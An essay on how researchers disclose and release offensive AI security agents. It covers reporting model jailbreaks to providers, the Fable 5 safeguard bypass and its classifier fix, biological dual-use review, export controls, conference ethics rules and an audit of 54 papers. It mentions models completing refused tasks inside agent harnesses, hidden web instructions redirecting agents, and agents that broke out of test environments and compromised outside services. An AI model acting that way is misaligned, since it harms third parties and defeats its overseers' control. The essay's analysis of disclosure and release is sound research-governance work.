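People who build offensive agents often find that the model refuses to help, and some find a way to get it to comply. Such a bypass, or "jailbreak", is a weakness in the model's safeguards rather than in the agent or the system it tests, so the model provider is the one to notify.

Researchers who study attacks on models have sometimes told providers about their findings before publishing papers or code. *RedAgent* (2024) reports that its researchers disclosed their findings to OpenAI and Meta and intended to publish their code only after the known threats had been mitigated. The *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) researchers reported their findings to the relevant providers before publication.

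In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2025) audited papers about offensive agents and found none that mentioned reporting a safeguard bypass to a provider. They conclude that researchers regard bypasses as a by-product of getting an agent to work, not as findings. They propose a common practice of telling the provider and allowing enough time for new safeguards before the technique becomes widely known.

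A researcher who wants to follow this proposal has to work out which channel to use. Anthropic's 2025 policy does not cover adversarial testing of its models and directs jailbreak reports to another address. A form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* accepts universal jailbreaks (those that work across many harmful requests) only if they concern biological threats. In mid-2026, Anthropic added a program for bypasses of the cybersecurity safeguards on one model, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but occasionally runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. The company may also consider other flaws that have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

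A bypass found while building an agent may have no specific steps that the researcher can report to the model's provider. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes research in which models often refused offensive security tasks when used directly but completed them inside an agent's harness. If the bypass depends on the harness as a whole, the researcher can't give the provider a single phrase to block. A provider that blocked all similar harnesses would also block authorized testers.

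#### What a fix looked like for Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

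Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the remedy, a new classifier that the company trained to check requests and answers. This smaller AI system blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Unlike a software patch, the new safeguard reaches every user at once because the model runs on servers the provider controls, so there's no need to delay publication while people install it. But it fixes only one technique, still lets a few attempts through, and blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Even this partial fix is unavailable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

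It's also unclear how serious the bypass was. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new, even though the response to it made the model unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but anyone with access to the same models could check it. SecurityWeek reports that in another dispute, over a researcher's claimed bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic said that some of the outputs came from something other than Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information.

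Software security has a widely used scale for the severity of flaws, and Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The draft has five levels, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could learn the technique. A common scale would help a provider decide which reports to handle first, but it would not determine how long a researcher should wait before publishing.

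Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats the most severe safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, much like software vulnerabilities. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, it tells the developer first and generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

Transluce's 60-day rule applies only if a specific and feasible technical fix exists. For other problems with a model's behavior, Transluce decides case by case whether advance notice would help. It may also withhold dangerous details indefinitely, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. Tying the wait to the chance of a fix is sensible, because a delay protects no one if it leads to no improvement. Still, this is one organization's policy, and someone who finds a bypass while building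 an agent has no settled practice to follow.

### An offensive agent that targets no particular flaw

Happe and colleagues consider disclosure "practically infeasible" for a general offensive agent because there is no particular flaw to report. They describe three things about such agents as indeterminate, meaning the author can't establish them in advance.

The same agent can act differently each time it runs, and the model's stated reason for an action may be made up afterward. This makes it hard to review the agent before release and hard to work out why it did something harmful.

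An agent's impact is also indeterminate, because it has no fixed list of flaws or targets. Hidden instructions on a website can redirect an agent scanning it to someone else's site. An agent can also go further than anyone asked, as in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and compromised outside services.

An agent's author can't predict who will use it. Security testers traditionally spent years in training, where they also learned the profession's ethics. An agent lets people skip that training, so they may lack the skill to judge what it is doing and have little sense of when they shouldn't use it.

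Happe and colleagues acknowledge that each of these has a precedent. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail, have unpredictable results but produce only a list of findings. A network scanner can have unpredictable and even catastrophic effects in a power plant, but few people are in a position to run one there. Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits, gave many more people access to attack tools, but its modules are curated and its operator chooses the target. In each case, limits in one area made up for missing limits in another, but Happe and colleagues argue that agents remove all the limits together.

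Because the impact is open-ended, the author has nobody to notify. The other two kinds of indeterminacy make it harder to find a substitute for disclosure, since the author cannot certify in advance what the agent will do and cannot rely on its users to be careful.

#### When the model changes and the tool does not

In a thought experiment by Happe and colleagues, a developer builds an offensive agent with the best available safeguards against attacking systems outside its assigned scope. Later, a user connects a newer model, or the provider upgrades the existing one. The tool is unchanged, but the stronger model gets past the safeguards, and the agent can now do things the developer could not reasonably have foreseen.

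They argue that the author in the example still contributed to the harm, but that it is problematic to blame people for something they couldn't have anticipated. The example also matters for publication because any judgment that an agent is safe to release applies only to the models available at the time.

An exploit usually becomes less useful as people install the patch, while an agent can become more useful every time someone releases a better model. Happe and Cito's offensive agent, cochise, improved by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared around November 2025. Jailbreaks, however, can become less severe over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. Anthropic's draft severity scale would have rated it higher in December 2021 but would rate it zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

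The thought experiment is a weaker excuse for authors than it first appears. Authors can't know exactly what next year's models will do, but after several years of rapid improvement, they should expect those models to be better at hacking. Happe and Cito therefore want papers on offensive agents to explain how future models could change the authors' assessment of harm. That seems fair, even if the explanation has to be partly guesswork.

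#### How far the argument goes

Security researchers published tools covering many flaws long before there were AI agents. Disclosure still works for Metasploit, the best-known example, because each exploit uses a particular flaw and its contributor can wait until that flaw is patched. An agent's general instructions can't be divided up this way. Password-guessing tools are a closer precedent, since they are decades old and work against any system with weak passwords. As with an agent's general instructions, their developers had no vendor to notify.

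Vulnerability disclosure also gives no guidance for some earlier tools, but agents replace more of the attacker's skill and labor. An author can't make publishing an agent safe by notifying someone and waiting, though that doesn't mean publishing it is wrong.

The argument also applies only to the agent, not to the flaws it finds. Happe and colleagues hold that researchers must report flaws in the usual way, whether a person or a model discovered them. An author could go further by running the agent on widely used software before releasing the agent, reporting any flaws it finds, and waiting for the patches. This would deprive attackers of some easy targets, but it would not cover software the author never tested, mistakes in how a single organization set up its systems, or flaws that only a later model could find.

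Many projects have no new flaws to report because they test their agents on practice targets. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) evaluated coding agents on deliberately vulnerable systems in isolated containers. Its paragraph on responsible disclosure says that the research found no previously undisclosed vulnerabilities, and that the team released the harness code but withheld the full logs to avoid distributing unnecessary attack material. The team had met its disclosure obligations without notifying anyone, but it still had to decide separately whether to release the harness.

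An author could also tell the companies whose models the agent uses. Three papers in Happe and Cito's audit describe contacting providers about dangerous capabilities the researchers had observed. A provider can then look for similar use and block it. This may be the closest thing to a fix for an offensive agent, but it only works where people use hosted models.

### The login-testing skill

Before releasing its skill, the university group tests it on a dozen websites with the owners' consent. On four of them, the same open-source login program accepts passwords it should reject. The group reports this privately to the program's maintainer, waits for a patch, and can then publish the details. On three other sites, the owners have turned off the limit on repeated login attempts. Once the group has told these owners and they have corrected their settings, it has completed the disclosure procedure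 for every flaw it found.

The group still has to decide what to do with the skill, which can find the same weaknesses on websites the group has never seen, including some that don't exist yet. A 90-day deadline has no starting date without a report to a vendor, and there is no patch to wait for. If the group waited a year anyway, it would face the same decision, but anyone who downloaded the skill would have better models to run it with.

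Coordinated disclosure also treats publication mainly as a matter of timing, with the full details eventually released. The group could instead publish the written instructions without the scripts, or give the skill only to organizations that prove they own the sites they want to test. It could also release everything, on the grounds that small organizations need the help and capable attackers already have similar tools. To choose, the group must compare the likely benefits and harms of releasing the skill at all, and coordinated disclosure includes no method for doing that.

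## What does dual-use research review offer, and where does it fit badly?

Dual-use research review is a procedure for deciding whether researchers should carry out work that others could misuse, and how much of it they should publish. Life scientists developed it because they faced a choice much like the university group's. A paper on how a virus spreads can help both health officials and someone planning an attack, and there is no vendor to notify. Reviewers weigh benefits against harms, but the procedure depends on funders, institutions and journals that can stop a project or a paper, and many agent components are released without involving any of them.

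### The Fink report

In 2004, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* proposed a review system for biological research in the United States. The report is usually called the Fink report, after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink. The committee found that no national or international body was responsible for judging, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. Existing rules protected laboratory workers and controlled access to dangerous pathogens, but didn't address what someone might do with the results.

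The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that needed extra review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon.

Review would start with a form that researchers already submitted to their institution's biosafety committee. About 400 of these committees were registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The local committee would approve most projects and refer the worrying ones to a national committee, and possibly to the NIH director. The report favored reviewing research this early because scientists discuss their results with colleagues and at meetings long before they submit a paper.

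The committee wanted scientists and journals to govern publication themselves. It recognized that leaving out methods would prevent other scientists from checking a result, while including them might help a weapons program. It also opposed a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research, arguing that vague rules would discourage work on defenses against biological weapons. It considered this a greater danger than accidentally publishing something harmful.

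### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted the other to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died.

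The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert board of the kind the Fink report had recommended, to review the papers. In December, the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, though its advice was not binding. According to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the government was also trying to set up a secure way to share those details with people who had a legitimate need. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of work for 60 days.

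The board met again in March, after the teams had presented new data and revised their papers. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the split. The majority thought the revised data were not "immediately enabling", meaning nobody could use them to cause serious harm in the near term, and expected that knowing the mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority considered Fouchier's data immediately enabling, and doubted that mutations selected in a laboratory would match those that arose in nature.

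The new data explain part of the reversal, but the board also had fewer practical options than it had expected. There was still no secure way to share the details selectively, so redacting the papers would have kept the methods from health officials as well as attackers. Some members also worried that other countries would be less willing to cooperate on flu if the United States withheld information with possible health benefits.

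The health secretary and the NIH director accepted the board's advice in April (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*), and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May (BioCentury, *H5N1 transmissibility paper published*, 2012). The dispute supported the Fink committee's case for early review, because the altered viruses already existed when the board saw the papers, and the board could influence only how much people learned about them. In March, the board had repeated its earlier advice that researchers should identify such problems well before a manuscript is ready.

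### US policy since 2012

The government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting. It added rules for research institutions in 2014 and for potential pandemic pathogens in 2017, then replaced all of these with a single policy in 2024. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and called for a new policy to replace the 2024 one.

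The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026. A project that applies for federal money now has to pass through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could produce any of seven outcomes and do serious harm to society, and signs a statement to that effect. The outcomes resemble the Fink report's list, with additions such as recreating an extinct pathogen.
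2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the researcher's institution helps to analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, the committee and the researcher also write a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome.
3. A single national panel, with members from fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, reviews the project and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
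4. The funding agency decides. It can't fund research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It can fund a project that merely had the potential to, once the plan includes changes to the experiments that keep it within the rules.

If a funded experiment may have exceeded the policy's limits, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to report it can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. Publication is a much smaller part of the policy, which recommends but doesn't require that journals review risky manuscripts more strictly.

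The government gave agencies 90 days to set up the national panel and 120 days to issue guidance. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned implementation date, but institutions have until January 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

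According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one considers the possible consequences of the research. This is better in one respect, because a list can't include an organism that nobody has thought of. But ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, objects that the policy doesn't clearly separate "dangerous" research from "potentially dangerous" research and that the penalties are high. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague.

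Critics of the 2017 rules had the opposite complaint. Reason (2025) reported that the federal panel reviewed only a few experiments and allowed almost all of them. Under either approach, much depends on who decides whether a project needs review. Researchers can easily conclude that a narrow definition doesn't cover their work, and a broad definition with heavy penalties may lead them to abandon useful projects.

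### How the idea reached AI

In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* urged AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and to learn from fields with more experience of it. The issue became more urgent the next year, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a publicity stunt.

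Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, broke the problem into five questions:

- What are the different ways to release research?
- When should researchers use each one?
- What process should govern the decision?
- Who should take part in it?
- Who should manage and pay for the process?

Biology already had institutions that dealt with process, people and money, including the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers. AI researchers could decide to withhold something, but they had no similar board to consult. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought an established process would also protect openness by stopping companies from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

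They argued that people often disagree about release because they hold different beliefs about the facts, even when they share values. Someone who expects another group to publish the same work soon will see little point in withholding it. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems within a few years may want to practice careful release now, even if today's systems don't need it. Evidence could, in principle, settle some of these disagreements.

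The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, took up the same debate in a 2019 essay on when it is appropriate to publish high-stakes AI research. By then, Google had said that it reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it. In the 2021 survey of machine learning researchers, a strong majority thought that institutions should review work for potential harm before publication. This is good evidence that researchers support the principle, though they may be less supportive when their own papers are under review.

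The early debate was mostly about papers and models, and few laboratories always released systems that others could run immediately. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that researchers were therefore already choosing what to share, often for practical or commercial reasons. An author who publishes an executable component can't choose to withhold a runnable version, because the component is useful only if it runs.

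### Reviewing the login-testing skill

Suppose the university asks a committee to review the login-testing skill before release. The seven biological outcomes don't apply, but the committee could adapt the reasoning behind them. The table compares the skill with a much more dangerous component.

| Question | Login-testing skill | Agent that could shut down a power grid on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it directly? | Yes, on any site with weak login handling | Yes |
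| How serious could the harm be? | Stolen accounts and locked-out customers | Long blackouts and possibly deaths |
| What does it add to existing tools? | Some convenience, since password-guessing tools are common | Possibly a great deal |
| Who needs it for defense? | Many small organizations | A few grid operators and researchers |
| Reasonable decision | Release, perhaps with changes | No open release |

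The severity of the harm is a better guide here than the H5N1 board's idea of "immediately enabling" information, because both components are immediately enabling and so is almost any security tool that works. The board favored full publication unless misuse could pose a significant near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. The 2026 policy likewise applies to research that could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The login-testing skill falls well short of either standard.

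Happe and colleagues apply dual-use review to offensive agents and suggest review boards whose specific job is to consider whether a release would spread dangerous capabilities. In their example, researchers with a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure would test it only in isolation and wouldn't publish it openly.

For the login-testing skill, the committee would be more useful if it met before the group wrote the scripts, because the group is more likely to see changes as a delay once the skill is finished. The committee could suggest a low limit on login attempts, so that careless users don't lock customers out, and a check for a file that only the site's owner could have put there. Both changes would guard against honest mistakes, but not against attackers.

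### Where the comparison with biology fails

An attacker who reads a paper about H5N1 still needs the virus, a suitable laboratory and the skill to use them. By the time of the Fink report, US law already required laboratories to register certain pathogens and barred some people from possessing them. The government also has a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes. These checks can stop an attacker even after the information is public.

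Offensive agents face few such checks. Happe and colleagues write that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas using a ready-made language model and distributing copies of an agent costs very little.

In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons, and they called for mandatory screening of DNA orders (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). If they are right, biosecurity will depend more on controlling materials, a safeguard that isn't available for software.

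The 2026 policy shows how much biological review relies on the physical step of making an organism. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if the software designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. An offensive AI agent needs no equivalent step, because the published software can carry out the attack.

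Misused software usually does far less damage than a pandemic would. An engineered virus could spread on its own across the world, while most break-ins affect one organization, which can often restore its systems. This makes a long review hard to justify for an ordinary agent skill, even though the skill is much easier to misuse than a biology paper.

Biological review also relies on funding for enforcement. The U.S. Government can require institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to form review committees. It only encourages other institutions to do the same, warning that they may otherwise lose eligibility for future funding. Many skill authors are individuals who need no grant, laboratory or journal. A hobbyist could write the login-testing skill in an evening and publish it before a university committee could schedule a meeting.

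Even the university group might have nobody to ask. Universities have institutional review boards, but Whittlestone and Ovadya describe the boards' job as assessing the risks that research poses to human subjects. If an attacker later uses the skill to target a shop, the shop's owner isn't a research subject. A university could widen its board's role, but this would cover only its own staff and students. Strict rules there might even leave more of the publishing to people who have had no help thinking about the risks.

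For many independent authors, the registry is the only organization they deal with that could review their work. It normally sees a component only after the author has finished it, which is too late to suggest a safer design. Components also change after publication, whereas a journal article stays much as the reviewers approved it. A skill may have a new version every week, and a 90-day review of each one would be impractical.

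The Fink committee warned that oversight in the United States would provide little protection unless other countries adopted it too. This limit of national rules is a bigger problem for software, since someone in any country can publish a component and people everywhere else can download it within minutes.

### The Wassenaar controls

Governments have already tried to restrict the export of offensive security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013, they added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items.

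The new control also affected ordinary security research. A researcher who finds a flaw may need to send the details, and often working code, to a vendor in another country. Bug bounty programs take reports from around the world. Critics objected that the rules hindered both, as Happe and colleagues recount. Researchers, bug bounty platforms and major vendors campaigned against the rules between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to implement the control as first written, and the countries narrowed it to allow harmless security work.

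Attackers and defenders use much of the same software, so a definition based on what the software can do will cover both. A license requirement then falls mainly on people who obey the law, since criminals won't apply for one. In this case, the rule could have delayed the private reports that get flaws fixed. ASM similarly worries that the broad definitions in the 2026 biology policy will stop research the country needs to protect itself from disease.

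Happe and colleagues advise governments drafting any future export controls to exempt research explicitly, define the controlled items narrowly, and involve security researchers. The advice is sound, but a narrow definition is difficult to write for agents because different instructions may turn an ordinary coding agent into an offensive one. A definition that leaves out coding agents would be easy to get around, and one that includes them would cover tools that millions of people use for ordinary work.

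### Dual-use assessments and threat models

Authors could instead assess the risks themselves and publish their reasoning. Happe and colleagues want journals and conferences to require a structured dual-use assessment alongside the description of methods. It would cover whether the work helps defenders more than attackers, what safeguards it has, whether the release can be reversed, and how easily others could deploy it.

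The university group could complete such an assessment in a day or two. It would write that the skill mainly helps small organizations, that anyone can delete the safeguards, that nobody can recall a copied folder, and that anyone with a suitable agent can run it. The last three answers sound alarming, but releasing the skill is probably still reasonable because the possible harm is limited. Reviewers would have to use judgment rather than count the alarming answers.

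For offensive agents, Happe and colleagues also propose that authors publish a threat model of the harness, an account of how it could cause harm. It would cover the actions the harness is designed to refuse, those it can't reliably prevent because the model's behavior varies, and what could happen if somebody modified the harness. Authors should also name the exact model versions they used and test at least two models, to separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

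These documents suit independent authors better than a committee does, because anyone can write one and a registry could ask for it with each upload. But authors have a reason to play down the dangers of their own work, and malicious ones will ignore the requirement or lie. A frank list of what a harness can't prevent could also help someone who wants to misuse it. Happe and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with open-source tools, whose published code can show attackers how to remove the safeguards.

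A more fundamental objection is that neither an author nor a committee can test a component with a model that doesn't exist yet. The H5N1 board faced a milder version of this problem because it defined research of concern by what people could reasonably anticipate from "current understanding", which changes as science advances.

The 2026 biology policy deals with changing risks by repeating the review. Researchers must keep evaluating their work and stop if the danger increases, and the institution's committee checks approved projects at least once a year. Repeated review works while the researcher still controls the project, but reviewing an agent again after publication could do little about the copies people already have.

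Repeated review is therefore most useful while the author is still withholding something, such as part of the code, or offering the agent only through a hosted service. Before a full release, reviewers can at least ask what would happen if the model were much more capable. A better model might make the login-testing skill work on more kinds of website, but the skill would still test only logins. In a general offensive agent, the model chooses what to attack and how, so tests with today's models are a much weaker guide to the harm the agent could do next year.

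## What do security conferences require, and what do authors do?

Security researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where other researchers review each paper and can reject it. An offensive agent in a conference paper therefore gets outside review that most agent components never receive. In 2026, six leading conferences had ethics rules: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, EuroS&P, ACM CCS, NDSS and AsiaCCS. Most of the rules concern what authors write about possible harm, not what they do to prevent it. When Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on offensive agents, 57 percent acknowledged that attackers could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported a concrete countermeasure.

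### The Menlo Report

Four of the six conferences refer authors, directly or indirectly, to the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapted the ethics of research on human subjects to research on computers and networks. Its four principles raise different questions about the university group's login-testing skill:

- Respect for persons means respecting people's rights, including their right to decide whether to take part. Site owners can agree to the group's own tests, but an attacker who downloads the skill won't ask them.
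- Beneficence means weighing benefits against harms and reducing the harms. The group would compare the small organizations that the skill helps with the shops that attackers might use it on.
- Justice means sharing benefits and burdens fairly. A shop could suffer an attack without ever having gained anything from the skill.
- Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open about the research. The group needs permission for its tests, and so will everyone who uses the skill later.

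The principles can conflict. Beneficence might support releasing the skill because the release would protect many more sites than it endangered, even though the owners of the endangered sites never agreed to the risk. USENIX Security tells authors who face such a conflict to explain what they decided and why.

### The rules for 2026

USENIX Security had the most detailed rules. Every paper needed an appendix titled "Ethical Considerations", up to a page long, and the chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Unless authors could justify another approach, they had to do the following:

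1. List everyone the research might affect, including the research team, companies and society at large.
2. Describe how the research and its publication might affect each of them, now and in the future. A violation of someone's rights counts as a harm even if it causes no tangible damage.
3. Explain what they did to reduce the harms, and list the harms that remain.
4. Explain why they decided to do the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

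The fourth step comes closest to the university group's question. USENIX Security acknowledges that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished research. It also warns authors against deciding first and finding an argument afterward, and against assuming a method is acceptable because an earlier paper used it. Approval from a university's review board isn't enough, because USENIX Security doesn't expect these boards to understand security research well.

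Authors may need help with such an analysis. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethics discussions in security papers often fall short because authors don't realize what their work could lead to. It names giving tools to malicious actors as one of the harms that publication can cause.

The other conferences asked for less. The call for papers for the *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* required a separate ethics section but let authors write "None" if they saw no issues. Reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a research ethics committee, which could recommend rejecting it. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* required an ethics appendix only for papers that raised ethical concerns, and pointed authors to the USENIX Security rules for details. Its examples were human subjects, user data and the analysis of real-world vulnerabilities. An offensive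 agent tested only on practice targets fits none of these examples, although CCS told authors to include the appendix if in doubt.

According to Happe and Cito, NDSS told authors to "proactively anticipate and address" the negative consequences of doing and publishing their research. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS gave authors only a sentence or two about ethics. The table is based on Happe and Cito's comparison of the six conferences. "Sometimes" means that a rule applied only to certain papers or was a recommendation.

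| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Stakeholder analysis | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Mitigations | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Discussion of dual use | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
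| Report on any ethics review | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Can reject a paper over ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No conference required every paper to discuss dual use, the main issue with an offensive agent. USENIX Security came close in its guidelines, which include the example of a method that attackers and defenders could both use to find vulnerabilities faster. It told researchers doing such work to think broadly about the consequences, from choosing a project to publishing the results.

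The disclosure rules were firmer. USENIX Security expected researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it. It could reject a paper if its authors had not reported the vulnerability before submission and had no convincing reason for the delay. IEEE S&P gave authors until the deadline for responding to reviewers. Its rule covered "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which arguably includes ways around a hosted model's safeguards, though the rule doesn't mention such methods.

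### What changes for 2027

USENIX Security and IEEE S&P have moved in different directions. For 2027, USENIX Security no longer requires an ethics appendix but strongly encourages one. Reviewers will still consider ethics, may ask authors for more information, and can recommend rejection on ethical grounds. The organizers expect most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and want to reserve detailed analysis for work with new or substantial risks.

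This is reasonable because a compulsory page on every paper encourages people to copy standard phrases. But the approach relies on authors and reviewers recognizing the risky papers. Someone who has built an offensive agent and tested it safely in a laboratory might sincerely regard the work as established research.

IEEE S&P, by contrast, now asks authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, to "discuss in detail whether and how these tools could be used for harm". All authors must fill in an ethics field when they register a paper, and accepted papers must include an ethics section. Authors can still answer "None", but the organizers now encourage them to explain why. This suits offensive agents better than the 2026 rule, under which authors who saw no problem were not asked to explain why.

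### The duty to share code

The same conferences also want authors to share their artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind a paper) so that other researchers can check the results and build on them. For an offensive agent, the main artifact is often the agent itself, so sharing it can make a working attack tool public.

USENIX Security's 2026 rules required an "Open Science" appendix that listed every artifact needed to evaluate the paper. Authors had to make these artifacts available when they submitted the paper, or explain why they couldn't. Acceptable reasons included license restrictions, possible harm to the people in a study, and the risk that attack methods would be misused "before defenses are deployed". The conference's separate call for artifacts gave exploits for unpatched flaws as an example of what authors might withhold. Authors who withheld some artifacts still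 had to share the rest, and the conference would reject even an accepted paper if they didn't have a satisfactory reason for withholding them.

The exception for attack methods suits an exploit better than a general offensive agent. An exploit's author can share it after a patch, but no single defense would make the agent safe to release. Taken literally, the exception would either never apply to the agent or apply to it indefinitely. The 2027 rules use the broader phrase "adversarial risk" and include no time by which defenses should be ready.

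USENIX Security also changed how authors can share artifacts with reviewers. In 2026, acceptance depended on authors keeping public anything they had provided at submission. For 2027, authors can give reviewers an artifact in confidence and state in the appendix that they won't make it public. This lets reviewers check that an offensive agent works without requiring authors to release it publicly.

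CCS also required an Open Science appendix, and accepted the risk of releasing attack methods too early as a reason to withhold an artifact. It encouraged authors to share a partial or redacted version that would still let reviewers assess the method. Reviewers could reject a paper if a missing artifact kept them from evaluating a central claim and the authors hadn't justified its absence. IEEE S&P strongly encourages sharing but doesn't require it, and repeats this in its 2027 call for artifacts.

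USENIX Security 2027 requires authors to explain a decision to withhold an agent but only encourages them to explain a decision to publish it, so publishing is easier for an author who is unsure what to do. The rules still allow withholding, and an author who clearly explains the agent's risks should qualify for the exception.

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, includes a related question in its author checklist about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The guidance suggests usage rules, access restrictions, or safety filters, and acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide. The question is useful because it is about the release itself, but it mentions data and models rather than harnesses or skills, so an author releasing an offensive agent that runs on someone else's model could answer that it doesn't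 apply.

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark of 91 tasks in which an agent uses a malicious skill. They made the tests safe to run by directing the harmful actions at inactive web addresses and fake credentials. This protection should remain in published copies unless somebody rewrites them. Most protections for offensive agents instead depend on where the author runs the agent.

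### How Happe and Cito audited 54 papers

Happe and Cito wanted to know what authors had been reporting before the 2026 rules could have much effect. They looked for papers from 2023 to 2026. A search of Scopus, an index of academic literature, produced 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, which Scopus covers poorly, so they also checked 186 papers that cited either of two early works on the subject and added 19 of them.

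Each of the 54 papers presented a system in which a language model chose and carried out attacks, and reported tests of it. Some systems required a person to approve the model's actions. The audit left out benchmarks, chatbots that only gave advice, and programs that only generated exploits.

Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven dimensions. They based ten on the Menlo Report and the conference rules, and added one about future models.

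| Dimension | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 37% had a separate section, and 31% had statements elsewhere in the paper |
| Stakeholders and benefits | All named someone who would benefit, and 56% named at least two stakeholders |
| Benefits and harms | 44% discussed both, but 7% explicitly weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual-use risk | 57% mentioned it, including 35% that gave a concrete example |
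| Future models | 17% discussed their effect, and 4% said that they could increase misuse |
| Protection of the experiment | 91% described at least one measure |
| Ethics review | One paper mentioned an ethics screening, and nine others might have needed a review |
| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | One paper found new vulnerabilities, and its authors reported them |
| Disclosure of safeguard bypasses | 17% bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the provider |
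| Release conditions | 39% published code, 11% printed the offensive prompts without the full code, 7% withheld or restricted the agent for security, and 43% didn't mention availability |
| Advice for defenders | 31% gave some, including 7% with advice specific to AI attackers |

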